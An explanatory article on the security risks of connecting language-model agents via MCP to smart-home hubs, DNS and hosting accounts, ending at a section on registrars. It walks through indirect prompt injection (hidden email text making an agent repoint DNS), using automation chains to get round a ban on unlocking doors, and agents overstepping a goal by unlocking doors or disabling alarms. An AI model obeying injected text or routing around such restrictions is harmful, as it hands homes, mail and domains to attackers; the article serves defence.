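# Giving language-model agents administrative access to smart homes, domain names and hosting accounts: the security risks

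## How a language model comes to control a home, a domain or a server

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to software tools and gives it some freedom to choose which to use and in what order. The trade publication TechInformed also counts memory and planning among the parts of such systems, and notes that some of them create further agents for subtasks without a person stepping in each time. A tool may only look up the weather, but people now also connect agents to the hub that runs a house's lamps, locks and heating, the accounts that control where a company's web address leads and where its mail goes, and the rented server that holds its website and customer orders. A sentence can then switch off a boiler, divert a firm's mail or delete a server, whether the user typed it into a chat window or someone else managed to get it into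 the text the model reads.

Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines it as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. A company that wants agents to use its service sets up an *MCP server*, a program that offers the service's functions as tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can then use them without custom-built code. In their July 2026 release announcement, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated build systems download the same packages repeatedly, so the figure is a better guide to developers' interest than to the number of households where an agent controls devices. Agents can also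 call a service's ordinary programming interface directly or run commands in a terminal, and the request follows much the same path.

### One request, end to end

The owner of a small online shop who works from home might connect one agent to her home hub, the service that publishes the records for her shop's domain (example.com), and the account that hosts the shop's website. One evening, she might ask it to dim the hall lamp to 30 percent.

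The program she types into (the *host*, in MCP's terms) has already asked the hub's MCP server what tools there are. Each entry in the answer has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the parameters the tool takes. The host puts this list in front of the model together with her sentence. The model picks a tool and writes a *tool call*, a structured request for software to execute. Shortened, and with an invented tool name, it looks like this:

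```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_light",
    "arguments": { "light": "hall", "brightness": 30 }
  }
}
```

This is still only text, and nothing has happened in the hall. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs this step, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the conversation. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Whether the owner is asked to approve a call therefore depends on the host program she chose and how she set it up.

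Inside the host, a smaller piece of software, the *client*, carries the call to the hub. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that each client talks to exactly one server, so this owner's host runs three clients. The client attaches the *credential*, a key, token or password that a service accepts as proof of the right to act. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send its token with every web request, in a separate header line. The model does not need to see the token, since it wrote only a name and two arguments. But when an agent works through a terminal and reads a key from a file, the key passes through the text that the model handles.

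The hub's token came from *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give an application limited, revocable access to an account without sharing the password. When the owner first connected the agent, her browser opened the hub's own login page. She signed in and approved the connection, and the hub issued a token to the client. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the problems with the older practice of giving applications the password itself. The application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could remove one application's access only by changing the password, which locked out all the others too. An OAuth token has a scope, which limits what its holder may do, and a lifetime. Many DNS and hosting companies also let a customer generate a token on a settings page and paste it into the agent's configuration,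 with no login step in between.

The hub's server must now check that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this particular server. It answers a bad token with the web error 401, and a good token that does not cover the operation with 403. If the token passes, the server executes the call. Hardt and colleagues explain that the server has little to do at this point because OAuth moves the decision about who may do what to the moment when a server creates the token. The receiving service can then simply validate it. A client may also hold a *refresh token*, a second credential with which it fetches new access tokens as the old ones expire, so a single approval can authorize requests months later.

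This check does not consider the reason for the request. One of the design principles in the Model Context Protocol architecture is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, whose full history stays with the host. This protects privacy, since the maker of a lamp hub should not see a chat about someone's tax return. But it also means that when the hub receives an instruction to set the hall lamp to 30, it cannot see what the owner asked for or which emails and web pages the agent had read before it wrote the call.

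Since the July revision, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement, a server can respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then sends the call again with the answer attached. Because the answer comes back through the same client, the service cannot verify that a person gave it.

The hub sends its radio command and the lamp dims. The server returns a short result, and the client passes it to the model, which uses it to determine whether the job is done. Error messages go back the same way, so the model can correct its call and retry. This loop makes an agent useful, but it also lets one sentence from the owner set off any number of calls. "Tidy up my domain's records" might produce twenty calls, and if the host does not stop for approval, the owner may read only the summary at the end.

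In practice, the check is often weaker than the specification describes. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the United States National Security Agency issued in May 2026, many implementations omit authentication entirely, and those that have it often do not distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. The July revision of the protocol came after this guidance but still leaves authorization optional.

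The chain can also be longer than in the hall lamp example. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that trust may have to span several systems and organisations. Suppose a third party, rather than the DNS company, runs the MCP server that the shop owner uses for her domain. The rules forbid that server to accept or pass on tokens meant for anybody else, so it needs its own credential for the DNS company's systems. The owner then relies on two checks, and on an intermediary she may know only by its name in a list of connectors.

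### The services, and what it means to administer them

All of this matters little for the lamp, but it does matter when the token grants *administrative access*, which goes beyond everyday use and lets the holder change what exists in an account, how it is configured and who else may enter. The line between everyday use and administrative access depends on the service.

A home hub is a box or program that links the devices in a house, such as lamps, thermostats, locks and cameras, and runs routines across them. Home Assistant, a widely used open-source hub, can act as an MCP server for outside agents (Home Assistant, *Model Context Protocol*), and Google is opening its own hub in the same way (Engadget, *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*). Dimming a lamp is everyday use, while adding a household user is administration. The new user has a separate login,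 which still works after the owner revokes the agent's token. Administrative powers reach further and have longer-lasting effects, but everyday use can also be dangerous, since it includes unlocking the front door.

A domain name depends on two services that people easily confuse, partly because one company often sells both. The owner registers, renews and transfers the name through the *registrar*. The registrar also gives the operator of the .com list the names of example.com's *nameservers*, the machines that hold the authoritative answers about the domain. The *DNS host* runs those nameservers and publishes the domain's records on them. An address record identifies the server that browsers should contact, and a mail record identifies where other mail systems should deliver. A change at the DNS host therefore alters one answer at a time, while a change of nameservers at the registrar replaces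 the source of all the answers at once. In April 2026, Cloudflare, which is both a registrar and a DNS host, opened domain purchases to agents (*Register domains wherever you build*, 2026).

Reading a domain's published records is everyday use, and it is harmless because anyone on the internet can look them up. Moving the nameservers is the clearest case of administration, because whoever runs the new ones decides where every visitor and email goes. Editing a single record is also administration, even though it looks minor by comparison, because it changes how the domain works for everyone who uses it. This is the change people most often want an agent to make.

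A hosting account is rented space on someone else's computers that holds a website's files, its database and usually its backups. The customer can manage it through a *control panel*, a set of web pages with buttons for common jobs, or send the same commands through a programming interface, as an agent does. Restarting a site is everyday use and takes it offline for a few seconds, while deleting its storage is administration and can erase the business's order history. The two tool calls look almost the same, each with a name and an identifier in a few dozen characters, so the size and format of a request don't indicate how much damage it can do.

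The shop owner's agent holds three tokens. The first gives it access to the home hub, which she granted through OAuth on an administrator's account. The second lets it rewrite every DNS record for example.com (a domain reserved for illustrations), but it doesn't have her registrar login, so it cannot change the domain's nameservers. The third gives it access to the hosting account, which contains the shop's website, database and backups. She set all this up over one weekend so that she could tell the agent "the site is slow, have a look" and it would investigate.

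### Where a wrong action starts

The DNS host receives an API call that carries the owner's valid token and points the shop's web address to 198.51.100.7, a stranger's server. This call could have come about in several quite different ways.

The first is an attack through text. While sorting the shop's mail, the agent read a customer's message that contained instructions to change the record, written in white on a white background. Security researchers call it *indirect prompt injection* when an agent reads material with hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them.

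It may instead be a simple mistake by the model. The owner had asked for a move to her new server at 198.51.100.70, and the model dropped the final zero.

The owner's request may instead have been ambiguous. Suppose she wrote "put the shop back on the old server", but she has had two old servers, and the agent chose the one whose address the hosting company has since given to another customer. The agent's guess was defensible and any colleague might have worded the request as she did, so it is hard to say that either of them made a mistake.

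Lastly, someone may have stolen the credential, say from a laptop or a carelessly shared configuration file, and sent the call from a script without involving the model.

NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies in five countries, is similarly broad. It covers both outside threats to agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. A DNS host has no way to distinguish between the two. In either case it receives a genuine token, a permitted operation and a well-formed address, so it changes the record.

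Theft is a partial exception, because the thief's request may come from an unfamiliar network address, which a service that checks addresses could flag, and some tokens work only with a secret key that the rightful client holds. But an ordinary bearer token, as Hardt and colleagues define it, works for anyone who has it. Each MCP request names the client program, but the sender fills in that name. The NSA guidance warns that an intruder who takes over a session can impersonate a legitimate client undetected.

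Human customers have never had to give reasons in a control panel either, but the person who clicks "delete" there is normally the person who wants the deletion, and has at least had the chance to read the page around the button. With an agent, a model composes the request from everything in its context, whoever wrote it. The service's check was designed when a click was decent evidence of what the customer wanted.

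The same lack of context makes it harder to find out afterwards what went wrong. The DNS host's log will show one authorised change to one record. The MCP server in between may have no useful log, since the NSA found that many implementations record only minimal operational data or nothing. The customer's message, the missing zero and the sentence about the old server are all in the conversation, which only helps if the MCP host kept it. After a theft, the owner won't find the thief's call in that conversation, because her agent never made it.

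## What an agent can do with control of a smart home

The shop owner connected her hub so that she could dim a lamp by typing a sentence. Depending on her hub and the options she left on, the same token may also turn on the oven, unlock the front door or create a login for a stranger. *Childproofing the Control Plane* (2026), an essay about access rules for agents, lists what a connected house can put under one controller: lights, heating and cooling, door locks, garage doors, alarms, cameras and presence data (who is at home). The table sorts such powers by the harm a wrong action can do.

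| Class | Examples | What a wrong action can do |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Lamps, blinds, music | Wake or annoy someone, until somebody switches it back |
| Cost | Heating an empty house, charging a car at the peak rate | Run up a bill that nobody sees for weeks |
| Physical safety | Boilers, ovens, electric heaters | Start a fire, freeze the pipes, leave a frail person in the cold |
| Entry | Locks, garage doors, alarms | Let someone in |
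| Surveillance | Cameras, presence data, device history | Show a stranger how the household lives and when it is away |
| Administration | Users, automations, add-ons, logs | Change who controls the house and what it does by itself |

The class depends on the situation as well as the device. A thermostat set two degrees too high affects comfort when people are home, but it wastes money if the house is empty for three weeks, and a boiler that shuts off in a hard frost can cause the pipes to burst. A smart plug is harder to classify because the hub may list it as a switch whether it powers a reading lamp or a fan heater. An owner who lets the agent operate switches but not heaters may therefore give it control of a heater without noticing.

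An agent can make a home less safe even when no attacker is involved. *Childproofing the Control Plane* gives a hypothetical example in which an owner asks an agent to make the house comfortable. The agent might adjust the air conditioning and close the blinds, as she wanted. But if it can also control the locks and the alarm, nothing in the goal stops it from unlocking a door for airflow or disabling an alarm that seems to get in the way. The example shows why the list of available tools matters more than the wording of the request.

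Administration comes last in the table because it changes what all the other devices do. An *automation* is a rule that the hub stores and runs by itself. When an event (the *trigger*) occurs and certain conditions hold, the hub carries out a list of actions. An *add-on* is an extra program that runs on the hub. Google already restricts much of this for human users. According to the household permissions that 9to5Google reproduces, ordinary members of a Google Home household cannot add or remove people, delete the home or set up presence sensing, and they can manage household automations only with extra access to settings.

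### Reading alone is an exposure

An agent that cannot control any device in a smart home may still be able to find out when the house is empty. Suppose it can read only the history of the front-door sensor, the hall light and the thermostat. On weekdays the door opens at 8.10, nothing changes until 17.40, and then the light comes on. In the second week of August nothing changes at all. A month of these entries provides a timetable of the household, which a burglar would find more useful than control of the lamps.

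Google advertises this kind of inference. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent*, reports that Google's early testers have used agents to count the week's loads of laundry, work out how long the lights stayed on, and tell a parent what the children did when they got home, with video clips. Google's Advanced plan, which early users of its agent connection need, includes up to 60 days of searchable event video and 10 days of continuous recording. Those figures describe Google's own service, and an outside agent may have access to less. A household manager must also specifically authorize access to the names that Nest cameras attach to familiar people, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Agents At The Door*.

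Withdrawing the agent's access later does not erase what it has already read. Whatever the hub returned is now part of a conversation, which the host program may store and which has usually passed through the model provider's computers. If the agent can also send email, someone who plants instructions in something it reads could have the household's timetable sent to them. The owner's approval also gives the agent the history of everyone else in the house, including children, lodgers and cleaners, whether or not anyone asked them.

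### Google Home MCP

Google opened its MCP server for the home, called Home MCP, to early access on 16 September 2026. In its developer release notes, Google (2026) presents it as a way for personal agents to interact with a smart home "safely". Google names Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity among the agents that can connect. At launch, only subscribers to the 20-dollar-a-month Advanced plan in the United States could use it. Mynavi News lists its five tools:

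- `list_homes` returns the homes in the account and their layout.
- `list_home_resources` returns the devices and their attributes.
- `list_home_states` returns the current state of each device.
- `list_home_history` searches past changes of state and events.
- `run_home_actions` operates devices.

Four of the five tools only read data, so every change, whether to a lamp or a thermostat, goes through the fifth, `run_home_actions`. Some host programs let a user approve a tool permanently. An owner who does that after dimming a lamp has also approved every other action that Google allows through `run_home_actions`.

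Google does not allow all of these actions. The launch reports agree that an agent cannot unlock a door through Home MCP, and Mynavi News describes this as one example of a wider ban on sensitive operations. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* lists two more, opening garage doors and disarming alarms, which would extend the ban to the whole entry class in the table. The ban applies on Google's side of the connection, so it holds regardless of what the agent has read, which model the owner chose or how she phrased the request. Google does, however, promote access to thermostats and camera history.

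Home MCP also has rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given time. Infobae's *Dispositivos de Google Home podrán ser controlados por cualquier agente IA* (2026) mentions them but gives no figure. For comparison, Google limits apps that use its Home APIs, the programming interfaces for the same devices, to 30,000 queries a minute for each project to keep the service reliable, according to its *Quota management*. A cap on that scale would stop a runaway loop from overloading Google, but it would not prevent a single harmful call, such as one that turns the heating off in January.

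The owner can revoke an agent's access at any time, in the Google Home app or on her Google account page, but the two may not have the same effect. The July 2026 version of Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*, which predates Home MCP, says that removing an app on the account page leaves it connected for any other household member who had linked it. To disconnect the app from the whole home, the owner has to use the Home app. If the same holds for agents, an owner who revokes access from her account page could leave her partner's connection to the same agent open.

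That guidance also describes finer permissions than the launch reports on Home MCP do. An owner can grant an ordinary third-party app access by device type and, for sensitive types, include or exclude individual devices. But if she grants a whole type, the app automatically gains access to any device of that type she adds later. If she approved access when her only camera was over the drive, the app could also use the one she later buys for the nursery. Engadget quotes Google as offering agents "all of the devices and event history" through Home MCP, so an owner should check the consent screen before assuming she can withhold one camera.

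Google's developer documentation, which Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Infobae reports that Taylor Lehman, a product manager for Google Home, advised users to read the developer policies and terms of service before connecting one. Those documents are unlikely to help users much in choosing an agent, although the risk Google describes depends on that choice.

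Setting up the connection is laborious. The owner must create a project in Google Cloud, enable the Home API, configure a consent screen, generate a client ID and secret, and publish the result as an app. Google suggests asking the agent to do this. The agent then helps create its own access, and may handle the secret, before the owner has decided how far to trust it.

### Home Assistant's two sets of tools

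Home Assistant lets the owner decide what an agent can control, and its defaults are broad. According to its documentation as of 25 November 2026, it groups the tools it offers agents into sets. The "Device control" set gives an agent the same powers as the hub's own voice assistant. With this set, the agent can see and operate only the *entities* that the owner has exposed on a settings page. An entity is one thing that the hub can read or switch, such as a lamp or the temperature in the freezer.

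Another set, confusingly called "Home Assistant", lets the agent read every entity, the logs and the history, and perform any action. On the hub, an action is any operation that an installed device or program offers, such as dimming a light, unlocking a door or switching off an automation.

A new installation makes both sets of tools available. The option to expose all tools is on by default and also covers sets that other software adds later, so an agent can gain tools without any new decision by the owner. People who connected an agent before this option existed keep the selection they had made. A read-only option is off by default and applies only to the connection's main web address. Each set also has its own address, which the read-only option does not affect, so an agent connected through one of those addresses can make changes even when read-only is on.

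The wide set requires an administrator account. A guest with an ordinary login therefore cannot connect an agent that can do everything, but the owner has to sign the agent in as an administrator. The shop owner did this, so her agent holds a token for an administrator's account. To control a lamp, she could have used the separate Device control address, which works with an ordinary account. If her agent runs in the cloud, she must also make the hub reachable from the internet, which many owners of local hubs had previously avoided.

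It is hard to say whether Home Assistant or Google's Home MCP is safer without knowing the settings. If Home Assistant exposes only three lamps, it reveals far less than Home MCP, which gives access to the history of the whole home. By default, however, Home Assistant allows more than Home MCP, including unlocking doors, which Google forbids.

Hospitable, which makes software for people who let out holiday homes, gives agents a tool that unlocks doors and advises customers to "treat it like handing someone your keys". It recommends naming the exact door and property, because the agent will act on a request to "unlock the villa" immediately. Google's assistant, Gemini, used to guess when several devices matched a command, but since November it has asked "Which bedroom?" instead, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Google Home* (2026). An outside agent might not ask.

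Amazon and Apple restrict who may connect. Tom's Guide describes Alexa+ as the centre of Amazon's system and Apple Home as dependent on Siri and Apple's own frameworks, with no equivalent of Google's opening to outside agents. The restriction keeps most agents away from the locks, but sets no rules for an agent that gets in by another route. HomeMCPBridge, a third-party Mac app, already provides such a route into Apple's system. It connects agents to HomeKit, Apple's framework for home devices, and lists locks and garage doors among the things they can open.

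### Why researchers bypassed the narrow interface

Device control is much safer than broader access, but repairing a smart home can require more. For *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) wanted an agent that could repair a smart home as well as operate it, for instance by finding a failed automation or dealing with a device that has gone offline. Home Assistant's interface for language models excluded all administrative tasks, so they connected their agent to the hub's general programming interface, with a token meant to simulate a privileged user's access.

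The researchers took precautions. They gave the agent a temporary token that an authorized user could revoke by hand. They wrote all of the agent's tools themselves and included none for the operating system or the network configuration. The test home had a mixture of dummy devices and real ones, such as a smart light, but no critical devices. The agent switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers asked it for information from the forbidden part of the system, it tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed only because none of them gave it access.

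The researchers then measured how well six models chose the right commands, using two sets of tests. The first was a random sample of 250 requests from the hardest category of HomeBench, a public collection of smart-home tasks. Each request in that category involves several devices and mixes valid and invalid instructions. The second set contained 25 failures that the models had to recover from, such as power cuts, cloud outages and threats to life. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote this second set, and the researchers checked it by hand.

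The score in both cases was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's commands that were right) with recall *R* (the share of the right commands that the model gave):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a request calls for four commands and the model gives those four plus a wrong one, *P* is 0.8, *R* is 1 and F1 is about 0.89. The table shows average scores in percent. "One answer" means the model replied once, without extra training examples, and "loop" means it repeatedly reasoned, acted and observed, a method called ReAct.

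| Model | Several devices, one answer | Several devices, loop | Recovery, one answer | Recovery, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2 | 85.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

Prompts optimized with training examples raised the best result on the device tasks to 89.9, again from Grok 4.1. For most models, working in a loop slightly lowered scores on these tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez conclude that agents working in a loop do better at recovery and recommend them for it. The results are too weak to support this conclusion, because with only 25 cases the margins of error are about 5 to 10 points either way, and the ranges for the different methods overlap for every model.

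Gemma is far behind on ordinary device control but scores about as well on recovery as plainly stronger models. All six models may be equally poor at repairs, or the test may give low scores to sensible repairs that differ from its single reference answer. The researchers also chose inexpensive models, and better ones were available by late 2026. Still, repair was the reason for giving the agent wider authority, and it was what the agents did worst in these tests.

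F1 also counts all errors equally, so the unnecessary fifth command in the example lowers the score by the same amount whether it dims a lamp or turns on the oven. Nobody in this study tried to mislead the agent, so the scores don't measure its resistance to attack.

### Whether a ban on unlocking makes the connection safe

Google's ban is the clearest safeguard in any of these connections. There is a good case for it, because an open door lets any passer-by into the house, and closing it later does not undo a theft. The ban does not depend on the model's judgement or the owner's attention.

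Hubs without such a rule seem to do little to stop an agent. The developer of *Mesa-core*, software that checks an agent's actions on Home Assistant against a list of permissions, writes that an agent will "happily unlock a door" if the prompt nudges it that way. In the project's own test, the first server to adopt the software blocked every action on forbidden devices, while servers without it blocked between 10 and 16 percent. An independent test might well find a smaller gap, though it is unsurprising that servers with no rule against an action usually allow it.

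One limit of the ban, as the table of harms shows, is that it covers entry but not heating, cameras or history. Someone who learns from the history that a family is away until Sunday can still break in through a window.

The more serious objection is that an agent forbidden to unlock a door can still cause it to unlock. Suppose the shop owner has an automation that unlocks the front door when she comes home. Her hub stores whether she is home in a setting that her phone normally updates. An agent that is not allowed to operate the lock, but is allowed to change this setting, can set it to "home", which triggers the automation and unlocks the door. No one has broken a rule, and the log shows an automation working as the owner designed it.

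An agent can cause any action it is allowed to order directly, and anything those actions trigger through a chain of automations. Removing its permission to unlock the door therefore protects the door only if no such chain ends in unlocking it. If the agent can also write or edit automations, it can create such a chain itself.

Triggers are hard to restrict because almost anything can be one, including a lamp, a temperature or a time of day. Since May 2026, a Google Home automation can also start when a camera detects a scene that the user has described in words. Google's examples in Droid Life (2026) include a red BMW entering the driveway. If an agent could attach a sensitive action to a trigger like that, someone could set off the action by driving a red BMW into the driveway, without access to the agent, the hub or the network.

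How much the objection matters depends on the platform. It matters little on Home Assistant with its default settings, because the agent can order the unlock itself. It matters more to a careful owner who has chosen Device control and left the lock unexposed. If she has exposed a harmless-looking switch called "guests tonight", and an automation unlocks the side door whenever that switch is on, the agent can unlock the door by turning on the switch.

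Many Home Assistant users also use unofficial tools. *The Unofficial and Awesome Home Assistant MCP Server*, from ha-mcp, lets agents manage automations as a main feature. Homey, another home platform, has an MCP server that lets agents work with its automations, called Flows. The same reasoning applies if one of those Flows opens a door.

In September, AI Central reported that agents could not create automations through Home MCP and that Google was keeping this for a later update. That update seems to have followed within months. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna*, Google's release of 11 November 2026 lets agents on Home MCP create and manage household routines and reach more devices than before. Google's developer release notes, which run to 19 November, have no new entry on Home MCP after the launch, so they do not show whether a routine written by an agent may unlock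 a door. Google could apply the ban inside routines as well, and has probably considered it. That would stop an agent from writing a new routine that unlocks a door, but any unlocking routine that a person had already written would still need separate protection.

This argument is inferred from how automations work, and none of these sources reports a burglary that happened this way. The attack would also require an automation that can open a door, which many houses do not have. But researchers have already carried out the first half of the attack, in which an outsider gets a home assistant to do something its owner never asked for, by using a calendar invitation to manipulate Gemini.

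Automations also outlast the conversation in which the agent wrote them. *Brand New Claude.ai & ChatGPT integration (ha-mcp)*, the developer's post introducing ha-mcp on the Home Assistant forum, describes asking a model to pause the evening music for three days. The model disables the music automation and adds another to turn it back on later. This is a sensible way to do the job, but it leaves behind a rule that will run after the chat is closed, when the owner is thinking about something else. A mistaken or malicious rule would also stay in place and run later.

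Revoking the agent's token may not remove the danger, because automations the agent created may keep running. Google warns that automations created by an ordinary third-party app "will no longer run as expected" once someone removes the app's access, which is vague but suggests that they stop working. The Google Home app also shows which app made each of these automations. Home Assistant stores automations in its own configuration, separately from the token used to create them, and keeps running them after the owner revokes the token. To find the agent's automations, she has to go through the list and recognise the ones she did not write.

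## What an agent can do with control of a domain name

The shop owner's second token covers the DNS records for example.com, so the agent can use it to change where the domain's web traffic and email go. Many of her other accounts depend on those records too, because her bank, payment processor and hosting company send password reset links to owner@example.com. Anyone who controls where that mail goes can request the links and receive them without knowing any of her passwords.

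### The records, by what a wrong value does

Each DNS record has a name, a type, a value and a cache time. The possible harm depends mostly on the type.

| Type | What it holds | What a wrong value can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The network address of a server | Send visitors to an error page or a stranger's site |
| CNAME | Another name to look up instead | The same, with the outcome in the hands of whoever controls the other name |
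| MX | The name of the server that accepts the domain's mail | Delay mail, bounce it or deliver it to someone else |
| TXT | Text, including proofs of ownership and rules for checking mail | Send real mail to spam folders, let forged mail through, or "prove" that a stranger owns the domain |
| NS | The nameservers that answer for the domain | All of the above at once |
| DS | The fingerprint of the key that signs the domain's records | Make the domain fail for everyone whose resolver checks signatures |

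A leftover CNAME record can let someone else take over a subdomain, sometimes long after the agent's mistake. Suppose a CNAME record makes shop.example.com an alias for a name at an outside shop-building service. If the agent cancels that service to save money but leaves the record in place, another customer may be able to claim the abandoned name and show their own pages to visitors to shop.example.com.

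TXT records look harmless, and an agent asked to tidy up may mistake a row of random characters for rubbish. Some of these records list the servers that may send mail for the domain, so deleting one can push the shop's invoices into spam folders. Others prove ownership. Google, for example, gives the owner a string, and once she has published it, Google accepts that the person who requested the string controls the domain. The registrar 101domain, in *Automating Domain & DNS with AI Agents*, suggests this as a typical job for an agent. But if a stranger requests a string and gets the agent to publish it, Google will take the stranger for the owner. The tool call looks the same in both cases. (TXT records on other people's domains can also carry instructions aimed at an agent that reads them.)

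The registry that runs .com holds the NS records for the domain as a whole, and the owner's DNS token cannot change them. But the token can write an NS record for a name below the domain, such as pay.example.com, and so delegate everything under that name to someone else's nameservers.

The registry also publishes the DS record, which is part of DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS. The DNS host signs the domain's records with a key, and the DS record contains that key's fingerprint. A *resolver*, the machine that looks up names for browsers and mail servers and stores the answers, can use the signatures to check that a record is genuine. If the fingerprint doesn't match the key, a resolver that checks signatures returns an error. Other resolvers still return the record, so the site can fail for some customers while the owner sees nothing wrong.

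A common cause is moving a domain to new nameservers but leaving the old DS record in place. Unstoppable Domains, another registrar, gives agents a tool that replaces a domain's nameservers and optionally accepts DS records in the same call, so the agent has to know to update both together.

### A wrong mail record, hour by hour

Some customers complain that their emails to the shop bounce, and the owner asks the agent to fix mail delivery. The cause is a full mailbox, but the agent copies a server name from an out-of-date help page into the MX record and sets a cache time of one hour. The cache time is how long a resolver may reuse an answer before it asks again. The old, correct record had the same cache time. One hour is also the default in Unstoppable Domains' record tool, which accepts anything from 60 seconds to a day.

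| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.40 | Customer A's mail provider looks up the MX record and caches the correct answer |
| 10.00 | The agent writes the wrong record |
| 10.05 | Customer B's provider has nothing cached, looks up the record and gets the wrong answer |
| 10.10 | The owner sends a test message from a private account at A's provider, and it arrives |
| 10.40 | A's provider's copy expires, and A's next message goes to the wrong server |
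| 11.29 | Customer C's provider looks up the record and gets the wrong answer |
| 11.30 | The owner restores the correct record |
| 12.29 | C's provider's copy expires, and C's mail arrives again |

The test at 10.10 misleads the owner because A's provider is still using the DNS record from before the change. The agent can make the same mistake if it checks its work by querying the DNS host directly, since the host returns the record the agent has just written. If the owner had corrected the error at 10.20, A's provider would never have received the incorrect record.

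If she corrects a record at time *c*, and the wrong version had a cache time *T*, the last wrong copies expire by *c* + *T*, whatever the cache time on the corrected record. If the agent had set the cache time to a day instead of an hour, C's provider could have used the wrong server until 11.29 on Wednesday. Administrators therefore often shorten a record's cache time before they change it and lengthen it again once the change has worked.

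The website and outgoing mail keep working. The effect on incoming mail depends on the server at the wrong address. If nothing answers, the sender's server usually keeps trying for several days, so the mail arrives late. If a server there refuses mail for example.com, the sender gets a bounce and has to send the message again. If it accepts the mail, a stranger has the message, even after the record is corrected.

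A wrong nameserver change to a .com domain can affect some visitors for up to 48 hours after it is reversed, because VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, lets resolvers keep nameserver records for that long. In *VeriSign's rapid DNS updates in .com/.net* (2004), from the NANOG mailing list for network operators, a participant wrote that VeriSign did not intend to shorten this period. It seems to have stayed the same, since Levine (2020), in *Don't need someone with clue @ Network Solutions*, quotes lines from the .com data that give 172,800 seconds, or 48 hours, for the addresses of nameservers. If the owner's agent changed her nameservers by mistake and she reversed the change at 11.30 on Tuesday, some visitors and email senders might not be able to reach her domain until 11.30 on Thursday.

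The actual delay depends on how the wrong nameservers respond. As another message to the list explains (NANOG (2004)), a resolver first gets the names of a domain's nameservers from the registry. When it then queries one of them for a record, the reply usually includes the domain's own copy of its NS records, which takes priority over the registry's copy. If an attacker runs the new nameservers, his copy replaces the registry's and he chooses how long it is cached, though many resolvers set an upper limit. If the agent has merely named a provider that has no records for example.com, nothing replaces the registry's copy, which can stay cached for the full 48 hours.

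Resolvers that have cached the old nameserver records will keep using them, so the owner should not close her account with the old DNS host on the day she switches to a new one.

### From one record to passwords and certificates

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction that gets the agent to change the domain's MX record to point to a mail server he runs. He enters owner@example.com on the payment processor's login page and requests a password reset, and the reset link arrives at his server. He can forward the rest of the mail to the owner's real server, so the owner may not notice any missing.

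The same attack may work on her registrar account, even though she never gave the agent that login. If the registrar sends reset links to owner@example.com, an attacker who controls the DNS records can use one to get in and then change the nameservers too. She can prevent this by using an address at a different domain for the registrar account. A second login step that does not go through email, such as a code from an app, also helps.

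Control of DNS also lets an attacker obtain certificates. A *certificate* is a file with which a server proves to a browser that it is entitled to use a name, and without a valid one the browser warns the visitor. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these files, mostly check control of the domain rather than anyone's identity. The usual procedure for doing this automatically is the ACME standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8555 in 2019. When the applicant chooses to prove control through DNS, it works as follows:

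1. The applicant asks for a certificate for example.com, and the authority replies with a random token.
2. The applicant combines the token with a fingerprint of its own account key and publishes a hash of the result in a TXT record at `_acme-challenge.example.com`.
3. The authority looks up the record and, if the value is right, issues the certificate.

An agent with the owner's DNS token can, in one tool call, add the TXT record that proves control of the domain for anyone requesting a certificate. An applicant can also prove control by placing a file on the website, so someone who can redirect the A record to his own server can get a certificate without touching the TXT records. The owner can publish a CAA record to restrict which authorities may issue certificates for her domain, but an agent whose token can write every record can change that one too. The certificate stays valid after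 she restores the other records.

Attackers used this whole chain in a campaign that the security company FireEye described in January 2019. It targeted dozens of domains belonging to governments, telecommunications companies and internet infrastructure providers in the Middle East, North Africa, Europe and North America. Later that month, the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out the method in Emergency Directive 19-01. The attackers obtained the login of someone who could change an organisation's DNS records. They then replaced address, mail or nameserver records with values that led to their own machines, where they could inspect the traffic before passing it on. Because they controlled the records, they could also get valid certificates and decrypt what users sent. The agency gave federal civilian departments ten working days to check their records, change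 the passwords on DNS accounts and add a second login factor.

The attackers in that campaign, which involved no language model, first had to obtain a credential that could change DNS records, and this was their hardest step. The shop owner has already given her agent such a credential. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes doesn't need to steal it, and a second login factor would not stop him because the agent's token works without one.

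### What the registrar controls

The DNS host controls where a domain name points, and the registrar controls whether the owner keeps it. An agent with access to the registrar account could make the owner lose the domain in several ways, some of which would take a long time.

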